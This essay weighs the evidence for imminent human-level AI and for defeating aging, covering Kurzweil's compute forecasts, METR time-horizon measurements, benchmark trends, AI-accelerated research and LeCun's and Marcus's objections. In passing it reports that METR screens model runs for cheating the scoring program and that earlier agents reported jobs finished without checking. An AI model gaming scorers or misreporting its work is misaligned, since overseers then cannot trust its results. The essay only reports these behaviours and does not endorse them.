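# The case for and against imminent human-level machine intelligence and immortality

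## What is being claimed, and what the words mean

Human-level machine intelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Radical life extension means lengthening human life far beyond past trends, for instance to an average of 110 years or more. The two subjects belong to different sciences, but some technologists treat them as one because they expect AGI soon and expect it to do the medical research that would stop people dying of old age. If they are right, some people now alive may never die of aging. Skeptics doubt that AGI is close, or that medicine can defeat aging within a lifetime even with its help.

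### Where the idea comes from

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. The statistician I. J. Good described a way this could happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most writers date it to 1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at intellectual work. Because that work includes designing machines, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge applied von Neumann's word to the arrival of superhuman intelligence. He expected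 it within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The hope of defeating aging developed separately. In *Escape Velocity* (2004), the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey argued that doctors could repair the damage that builds up in an aging body, and that repeated repairs might postpone death faster than the years bring it closer. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil combined the two hopes in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In the future he describes, as summarized in Amnon Eden's *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), people merge with their technology and leave disease and aging behind.

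In an interview for BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, Kurzweil, now 78, expected human-level AI by 2029, a date he first gave in 1999, and the singularity in 2045. He also expected longevity escape velocity, when medicine adds at least one year to a person's remaining life expectancy for each year that passes, between 2029 and 2035. Gefen (2026), in *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'*, reports his latest estimate for escape velocity as around 2032.

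"Singularity" is the most ambiguous of these terms. Broadly, it means a predicted point at which machine intelligence changes human life in ways no one can foresee. Eden finds that writers use the word for two very different events: the rise of machines far more intelligent than people, which they mostly present as a danger, and the enhancement of people themselves, which they mostly present as salvation. Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 includes elements of both, since he speaks of humans losing control of AI and also of humans merging with it.

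### The three claims

Talk of the singularity runs together three claims that need separate evidence:

1. Human-level machine intelligence will arrive within years or a few decades.
2. People now alive will escape death from aging.
3. Human-level machine intelligence, once it exists, will bring that escape about.

If human-level machines come soon and defeat aging quickly enough, people now alive will benefit. But either the machines or an escape from aging could come without the other, so someone who argues for one claim may doubt another.

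De Grey's 2004 article is the clearest example of a case for defeating aging that does not rely on AI, which it never mentions. He identifies seven categories of molecular and cellular damage and argues that each has a foreseeable therapy. He was also more cautious about dates than his reputation suggests. He wrote that effective therapies for people were probably at least 25 years off and that "it could certainly be 100 years", which would be too late for nearly everyone who read him in 2004.

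Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of 2024, reasons the other way round. Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. He sets aside the question of when what he calls powerful AI will come, assumes that it comes reasonably soon, and asks what follows in the next five to ten years. His guess is that it would pack 50 to 100 years of ordinary biological progress into that time. Human lifespan might then double to about 150 years, which might in turn buy enough time to reach escape velocity, "although there's certainly no guarantee this is biologically possible". Every step waits on the one before. If the machines are thirty years late, so is the medicine, and a reader who rejects his view of AI has no reason left to accept his timetable for aging. (Amodei does not expect a singularity in the sense of a world transformed within days. Experiments take time, he points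 out, however clever the experimenter.)

Someone can expect superhuman machine intelligence without expecting it to save them. Vinge, for example, thought it was close and probably unstoppable, and he counted the physical extinction of humanity among the possible results.

### How high is "human level"?

Forecasters who seem to disagree about a date often have different kinds of machine in mind. Kurzweil's forecast of AGI by 2029 uses a fairly loose description. BBC Science Focus describes this AGI as software that would match or surpass human abilities across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and that could learn new skills and adapt to new situations. The magazine doesn't specify how wide the range is or which humans the software would have to match.

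Amodei's definition is more exact. His powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and can independently carry out tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct laboratory equipment and robots. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei repeats this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay on the risks of AI.

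The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, wanted a threshold for AGI that a panel could agree had been passed. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, judged by the standard of 2025, and cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labor.

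AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines two thresholds the survey asks about. High-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

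| Whose bar | Compared with | Range of work | Physical work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, as described by BBC Science Focus | Humans in general | A wide range of cognitive tasks | Not mentioned | No condition |
| Amodei | Nobel Prize winners | Most relevant fields, in tasks lasting up to weeks | Only through tools and robots it controls | No condition |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Professionals at the 90th percentile | 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Excluded | At most five times human labor |
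| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Human workers | Every task | Not excluded | Cheaper than humans |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Human workers | Every occupation | Not excluded | Cheaper than humans |

The last two rows describe almost the same thing, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, but researchers' forecasts for them are 56 years apart. In the latest round, with answers from December 2024, they gave an even chance of the first by 2042 and of the second only by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap a year earlier and could not explain it. They suggest that respondents may picture physical work when they read "occupation" and forget it when they read "task". Respondents also had to think about truck drivers and surgeons before they reached the question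 on occupations, which may have made them more cautious.

Under a looser definition, AGI can count as having already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a small survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, which defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones outside its training, at least as well as a well-trained person. Of those researchers, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists.

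Amodei's standard is the one that matters for the link to aging. A machine that cannot wire a house would fail the AI Impacts test but might still be excellent at biology. A magazine might call a machine AGI if it merely equaled the average person across many tasks, but such a machine might add little to medicine. Time horizons offer a way to track progress without choosing any standard. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

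### Life expectancy, maximum lifespan and the Gompertz law

Demographers calculate life expectancy for a given year by imagining a group of people who face that year's death rates at every age, and averaging their ages at death. Death rates change during a person's lifetime, and as de Grey points out, real people outlive the figure if medicine keeps improving.

Maximum lifespan is the greatest age that anyone reaches, and average lifespan can rise a lot without changing it. If 40 of every 100 people die in infancy and the other 60 die at 70, life expectancy at birth is 42. If all the infants instead lived to 70, life expectancy would rise to 70, though no adult would live longer than before. Much of the twentieth century's gain was of this kind, which weakens one of Amodei's arguments. Life expectancy went from about 40 to about 75 in that century, and he calls a second doubling, to 150,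 "on trend". He concedes that the first doubling came mostly from preventing early deaths and that the second would have to come from slowing aging itself. He expects the trend to continue anyway, although there is no known treatment yet that would make this happen.

The obstacle is a pattern that the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz discovered in 1825. An adult's yearly risk of death grows by a constant factor with each year of age, and Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2019), in *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*, put the doubling time at about eight years. At that rate, a person whose risk of dying within the year is 1 in 1,000 at 35 faces a risk of 2 in 1,000 at 43, 4 at 51, 16 at 67, 64 at 83, and 256, or about one in four, at 99. Half of such people die by about the age of 82. Lowering the starting risk changes this very little. Halving the risk at every age would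 be a triumph by the standards of medicine, but it would add only about eight years to each person's life.

Researchers dispute whether the doubling ever stops. Studies in the 1990s found that death rates climb more slowly after 80 and then level off, which would mean that human lifespan has no fixed maximum. Gavrilov and Gavrilova attribute much of this pattern to faulty records. When they compared American death records for people born in 1900 with censuses and birth certificates, they could not confirm the stated age in 12% of cases at age 100 and 35% at 109 and over. After they excluded the doubtful cases, mortality kept rising with age. Some people doubt even the record of 122 years, held by Jeanne Calment of France, because they suspect that her daughter took over her identity, but most scientists accept it. Even if death rates do level off, about half of the people who reach the plateau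 would still die each year, according to an early estimate.

All these measures depend on recording deaths, so testing a treatment with them takes decades. Researchers therefore look for a biomarker of aging, a measurement meant to show how far a body has aged. Amodei guesses that a reliable biomarker may be the most important thing missing. He also admits that if scientists doubled the human lifespan within ten years, they might not know it by then.

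### What "immortality" could mean

Immortality has at least three senses in this debate. In the plainest, people stop dying of aging, so the yearly risk of death no longer rises with age and a 90-year-old is as safe as a 30-year-old. A weaker sense is longevity escape velocity, in which bodies still age but treatments improve fast enough to keep pace. De Grey compares it to jumping off a cliff with a jet pack, where survival depends on whether the upward push comes in time and is strong enough. Because the risk of death rises by roughly 10% with each year of age, he says death rates must fall by about 10% a year. If the two rates match exactly, a person's own risk stays constant.

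The third sense is mind uploading, which means capturing the pattern and dynamics of a brain and running them as software. Amodei thinks this is almost certainly possible in principle but expects it to take longer than the five to ten years he writes about. Even if it worked, no laboratory result would settle whether the copy was the same person or someone new with that person's memories.

In the two bodily senses of immortality, people still die from causes such as car accidents, viruses and wars. Suppose that aging ends and everyone faces the same 1 in 1,000 risk of death each year, forever. The chance of surviving *n* years is then 0.999 to the power *n*, and the mean remaining life is one divided by the risk, or about 1,000 years. The median is lower, at about 693 years, because a few very long lives pull up the mean. One in ten people dies within the first 105 years, and only about 37%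 survive 1,000 years. Both the mean and the median are still far longer than the 47 years under the Gompertz law.

The level at which the annual risk of death stops rising matters as much as whether it stops. If it stayed at the 64 in 1,000 of the 83-year-old above, the mean remaining life would be about 16 years. Gefen reports that Kurzweil expects people to go on dying of accidents, violence and infections, and Kurzweil told BBC Science Focus that escape velocity "doesn't guarantee you'll live forever". For anyone to have a real chance of living forever, the combined risk from all causes would have to keep falling quickly toward zero. If it started at 1 in 1,000 and fell by a tenth every year forever, the chance of ever dying would be about 1 in 100.

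## The case that human-level machine intelligence is near

The claim about machines is backed by far more measurement than the other two. Proponents argue that the abilities of AI systems have risen along a steady curve for years, that the causes of the rise are still at work, and that the curve will reach skilled human performance within a few years. Kurzweil made the best-known early argument of this kind in 2005, but he measured computers because AI systems then had few general abilities to measure.

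### Kurzweil's calculation

Kurzweil compared the brain's computing power with the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. The steps below combine his summary in Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005) with AI Impacts' reconstruction of his book's reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

1. A machine needs about 10¹⁶ (10 quadrillion) calculations per second to do the work of every region of the brain.
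2. Computation gets exponentially cheaper. In 2005 IBM's supercomputer Blue Gene/L performed 10¹⁴ calculations per second. By about 2020, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶.
3. Hardware alone is not enough, so engineers must also learn the brain's methods. The resolution of brain scanners doubles every year, and working models of brain regions soon follow the data. By 2029 a computer passes the Turing test, which means that people conversing with it cannot tell it from a human.
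4. In the early 2030s $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world spends $10¹² a year on computing. That is a billion purchases of $1,000, so each year's new machines add 10²⁶ calculations per second, about the capacity of all human brains together.
5. By the mid-2040s $1,000 buys 10²⁶ on its own. Each year's new machines then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and this is Kurzweil's singularity.

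The first two steps are stronger than they look, because exponential growth quickly makes up for a bad estimate. In Edge's *THE SINGULARITY*, Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was twice the figure he gave Forbes, but that difference delays the crossing by only one doubling. If the true figure is 100 times higher, the delay is just under seven doublings, or about 13 years if the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years. At that rate, the crossing would be delayed by a century only if Kurzweil had underestimated the brain by a factor of about a million billion.

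The last step, from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶, takes 30 doublings. Kurzweil allows about 14 years, or one doubling every five or six months. That is far faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil expects growth to speed up because better computers help people learn to build better computers. Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. If *V* is proportional to *W*, and *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*, both grow exponentially. If the resources devoted to computing also grow exponentially and multiply the rate of learning, each doubling takes less time than the last. Kurzweil finds such curves across many technologies and calls the pattern the law of accelerating returns. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* suggests that he is cherry-picking, since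 he leaves out plenty of technologies that have broken this law.

Cheaper computation and growing spending on it still matter, and the present argument also starts from them. The estimate of the brain's power matters less than it did, because people can give a machine the brain's work and grade the results without knowing how many calculations a brain performs. The third step has held up worst. Kurzweil was right when he told Forbes that the controversy had moved to the algorithms, but today's leading systems learned from enormous amounts of text and from practice on problems, not from brain scans. A list of his predictions in Computerwoche includes computers simulating the entire human brain by 2025, which none has done. AI Impacts also points out that he never expressed the pace of software progress in years, so he had no basis for assuming that the software would be ready when the hardware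 was. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, thought it would come much later, because of what he called a complexity brake on understanding the brain. AI Impacts also sees no reason why the great disruption should wait until 2045, when machines would have a billion times humanity's capacity, since they would match it in the early 2030s.

### Computation, efficiency and money

The modern argument also begins with computation, but with the amount developers use to train a single AI model. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until it predicts its data well, and models have improved fairly regularly as developers have used more computation to train them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train the leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Its researchers also estimated that better methods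 halved the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so the same amount of computation could achieve nearly three times as much after a year. The two effects multiply, so developers gained the equivalent of 11 to 14 times as much computation every year.

Chips got cheaper, but much of the growth came from spending. Epoch estimates that the cost of training the most expensive models has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, costs rise 80-fold in five years, so the trend can't go on for long. Proponents therefore need the machines to become valuable enough to pay for the next round, or better methods to become the main source of progress, before the money runs short.

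Another input, reinforcement learning, may explain why progress sped up around 2024. After a model has learned from text, developers give it problems to solve and reinforce whatever led to right answers. When this stage used a tiny share of the computing budget, a company could easily increase it tenfold, but once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. For this reason, the essay *METR Time Horizons* expected progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027, although it still held that the recent pace suggested AGI within about three years.

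### How fast the scores rose

More computation each year could bring little improvement, so the argument also needs evidence about results. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests on one scale, adjusting for each test's difficulty so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and its GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Neither of two estimates of the recent pace shows a slowdown. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, puts the rise since August 2025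 at 16.4 points a year, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of a report by the company.

Single tests have given way more dramatically. Their authors had designed the three below to be especially hard for AI.

| Test | Best score when new | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Low single digits, March 2025 | 77%, Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 |
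| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, March 2026 | 30%, Claude Opus 5, July 2026; 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

ARC-AGI-2 consists of colored-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level problems that can take specialists weeks.

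Two of the later scores need qualification. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, not 62.7%. Both scores are real and date from the same day. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 62.7% with the surrounding software it uses for every company's model, and 99.9% with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's memory. Only the lower score is comparable with those of earlier models, and it is still more than 100 times the best score of six months before. On FrontierMath, the first and last scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected version in June 2026, which reduced the top tier from 50 problems to 43. A correction of that size cannot explain the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

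Skeptics can answer that companies train for famous tests, and that solving a puzzle with a known answer is a poor substitute for research. Proponents can now point to mathematics problems that nobody had solved. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to settle long-standing open problems. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He wrote that the proof was first 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which software checks every step, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. This checking leaves little room for errors in the reasoning, but mathematicians must still confirm that the formal statement matches Riemann's hypothesis. If the proof holds, it shows that AI can do more than repeat what people already know.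 It wouldn't show that AI can do most intellectual work, because in most fields software can't verify every step.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Test scores have no natural unit, so nobody can say how many points on Epoch's index make a competent lawyer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed human working time as the unit. METR's researchers noticed that AI systems often had the skill for each step of a job but failed to string many steps together. They also found that the time a task takes a human expert strongly predicts whether a model will complete it.

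METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR has well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert estimate where METR has no reliable times. The AI model, running in software that lets it use tools, attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring program.

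METR finally fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the model's predicted chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the task and not how long the AI works, which is usually much less. Nor does every task of length *h* have an even chance of success. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the horizon METR then gave it, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

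The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. That ratio implies a *b* of about 1, and a curve of that shape would put the 99% horizon at around ten minutes. This figure is only a rough illustration, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons and would need many more very short tasks to measure them properly. Still, the 50% horizon doesn't show that an employer who needs work to be right nearly every time can leave the model alone for two days.

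The 50% horizons have grown as follows.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

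The first four values come from the version of the measurements that METR (2026) released in January, which used more and longer tasks than before. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the values for recent models by up to about a fifth. The change of version alone had raised GPT-5's value from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, so none of these numbers should be treated as accurate to the minute.

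The trend is steadier than the numbers. From 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is a factor of 274, or about eight doublings in three years, which makes one every four and a half months. METR's first estimate, for models from 2019 to early 2025, was a doubling every seven months. In January 2026 it gave a much faster 89 days for the period since 2024, and most later estimates come to around four months. Epoch's index points to the same pace. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index go with one doubling of the 80% horizon, so 14 to 16.4 points a year would mean a doubling roughly every four months. (The two measures are not independent witnesses, since both rest on tests with checkable answers.)

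Two reanalyses from late 2026 mostly support the trend. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times, including people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 16-hour horizon could be seven hours or 37. At a four-month doubling time, that shift equals about five months of progress. The trend itself could be biased if METR's most skilled people attempted the hardest tasks, because their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

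In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questioned METR's assumption that multiplying the human time for a task by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that this holds fairly well except between about two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder. A model's horizon could therefore grow from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Part of the early growth after GPT-4 thus required little gain in ability. But the models of 2025 and 2026 already had horizons beyond that range, and their horizons kept doubling.

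### Carrying the line forward

A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year. Going from 16-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks takes about seven doublings. Counting from March 2026, when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, AI would reach year-long tasks in July 2028 if the doubling time is four months, and in April 2030 if it is seven. Requiring 80% reliability lowers the starting point to four hours, which adds two doublings and moves the dates to March 2029 and June 2031.

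Even a threefold change in the bar makes little difference on a curve like this, so proponents are not much troubled by arguments over definitions. The pace matters much more, and the calculation assumes that it will hold for seven more doublings. In METR's 2025 paper, an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line, and also better than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date. METR sees no use in fitting an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because growth has not slowed and the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential. Tiny differences in the data would put the ceiling almost anywhere. This is a fair reason to distrust anyone who claims to know where the ceiling is, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling.

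The extrapolation's starting point is also weak. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its tasks were long enough. The extrapolation therefore starts at the limit of what METR could measure and extends to 125 times that limit.

In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes far longer tasks, and the exponential trend continues where a program can check the result, while models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026),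 citing the news site The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about one human working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. Going from 40 hours to 2,000 takes between five and six doublings, or about 20 months at that pace. Counting from the model's release in September 2026, that gives May 2028, close to the earlier of the first two dates. That pace also means that the slowdown some expected for 2026 had not appeared by the autumn. But the human times for the added tasks are estimates, and errors are hard to catch for tasks this long.

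If the line does reach 2,000 hours, the machine would succeed half the time at well-specified computing projects that take one person a year. That falls short of every definition of human-level intelligence in use. METR says its two-hour tasks are ones that would take two hours for a newcomer to a project, not for an employee who knows it well. It also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

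Proponents have a good answer to part of this. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting levels. A field that lags behind software by a factor of 100 is fewer than seven doublings behind, or a little over two years at the present pace. On this view, unevenness only means that machines reach human level in different fields at different times over a few years. The reply works only if the lagging fields improve as fast as software. Naam's main objection is that they don't, and that on real research tasks inside AI companies the horizon is far shorter and grows more slowly. The newest models have not settled the matter. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). It and Claude Fable 5.2 now lead Epoch's index, but neither met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees (Hong, *How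 good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

### AI that speeds up AI research

All of these dates are based on the assumption that people will keep improving AI at the same pace as before, but many proponents expect the pace to rise. Much of AI research consists of writing code, running experiments on models and reading the results, and AI systems are already good at writing code. As they take over more of the research, each generation of systems should arrive sooner than it otherwise would and do the research better. This is Good's intelligence explosion, except that it can begin with a machine that excels only at AI research, before any machine surpasses people at everything.

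Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that this loop was already speeding up Anthropic's work, and that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors on its own. By September 2026 he believed such self-improvement was starting across the industry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the process as a series of promotions. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that he regards that model as the automated research intern he had been working toward, which OpenAI defines as a system that can handle well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. OpenAI hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The most detailed version of the idea is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several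 co-authors. In it, a company automates first the programming in its research and then the research itself, and makes years of progress in months.

The extrapolation is sensitive to small changes in the doubling time. If the next doubling takes four months, but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28. If that pattern never stopped, the doubling times would add up to 40 months, and the time horizon would pass every limit by then. Nothing real grows without limit, but this is the arithmetic behind the idea of a singularity. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, seven take 38 months, and growth keeps slowing. Which of these happens depends on whether better AI speeds up research faster than the remaining problems get harder.

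METR's early data favored neither, since a plain exponential fitted them best. In November 2026, after 11 weeks of work inside Anthropic, METR reported that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Proponents have waited for a result like this, and thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took it to mean that full self-improvement could be less than a year away. METR was more cautious, warning, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR saw nothing in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about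 such obstacles several times during the investigation and had little confidence in the finding.

People could also decide to slow the loop. Amodei, who firmly believes in it, has asked every leading company to hold back. His second essay on the subject, which thezvi describes in *AI #197*, sets out what he wants legislation to require. If governments and companies agreed, the dates above would slip, even if the trend behind them is sound.

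## The case that human-level machine intelligence is not near

People have different reasons for doubting that human-level machines are close. Some think that today's methods lack an ingredient that more computing power won't supply. Some accept the methods but expect progress to level off. Others accept that machines could gain almost any ability, and doubt only that they would change ordinary life quickly. These reasons are independent, so a result that refutes one may not weaken the others.

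### An ingredient is missing

Yann LeCun, who built the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s, spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, then left to pursue a different approach from the rest of the industry. His company, AMI, reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting the next word of a text. LeCun agrees that they are useful, but he thinks no amount of text will give them the understanding a child or an animal gets from watching things happen. In September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that the technology was not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026).

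He supports this with a calculation set out in Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, more than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. At three bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, which comes to about 115 terabytes. The child has therefore taken in more data than the model.

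However, bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. One moment of a child's view is almost identical to the next, while varied text repeats itself much less. Children born blind also learn how objects behave. The calculation shows that text leaves out an enormous source of data, but it doesn't show that a system needs that data to be intelligent.

LeCun uses a pencil balanced on a fingertip to show what he thinks is missing from systems like ChatGPT. A small child knows that the pencil will fall, though nobody can tell which way. ChatGPT, he argues in Kurir's *Pametniji od pacova*, would try to calculate one exact outcome. This is a little unfair, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and can therefore represent several outcomes at once. The difficulty is real for video, where there are far too many possible next images to list. LeCun's alternative,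 the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, predicts an abstract description of what comes next and ignores details that nobody could predict. It would predict that the pencil will fall, but not in which direction. AMI may deploy such a model in industry as early as 2027.

LeCun argues that language models are good at recalling things and bad at anything new. In a 2025 podcast interview quoted in Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, he said that a model might feel like having a PhD at your side, but that it was a system with a gigantic memory and not one that invents solutions. AI has since helped to settle open problems in mathematics whose solutions were in no training text, which is evidence against his claim. In an October 2026 talk in Seoul, reported in 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), LeCun said that language models excel at coding and mathematics because these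 involve predictable sequences. He now points to the physical world, arguing that no car can drive itself everywhere, yet any teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice.

Proponents can accept that and still expect Amodei's powerful AI soon, since his definition doesn't require a body. LeCun's dates are also closer to theirs than his language suggests. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade. He disagrees with the industry mostly about how to build it.

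Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks are not enough on their own. Their output is plausible but not always true. In 2022 he proposed combining them with symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules. Amodei holds nearly the opposite view, that clever methods matter little compared with computing power, data and the length of training.

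Marcus now says that the industry has quietly taken his advice. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) explains his case through the example of the harness, the conventional software that surrounds a model, runs its tools and controls what information reaches it. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the harness of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The harness had more than 500,000 lines of code, and researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. The columnist, who builds such systems for companies, recalls that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps would lose track of its task. It might report a job finished without checking, or forget the middle of a long one.

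The 98.4% is a share of the harness's code, which doesn't include the model, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the intelligence comes from rules. The ARC-AGI-3 results are better evidence for Marcus, because GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the harness. He has a good case that networks alone were not enough. But if the missing part is conventional software, and companies have been adding it since late 2023, as he says, he can no longer cite its absence as a reason to expect a long delay.

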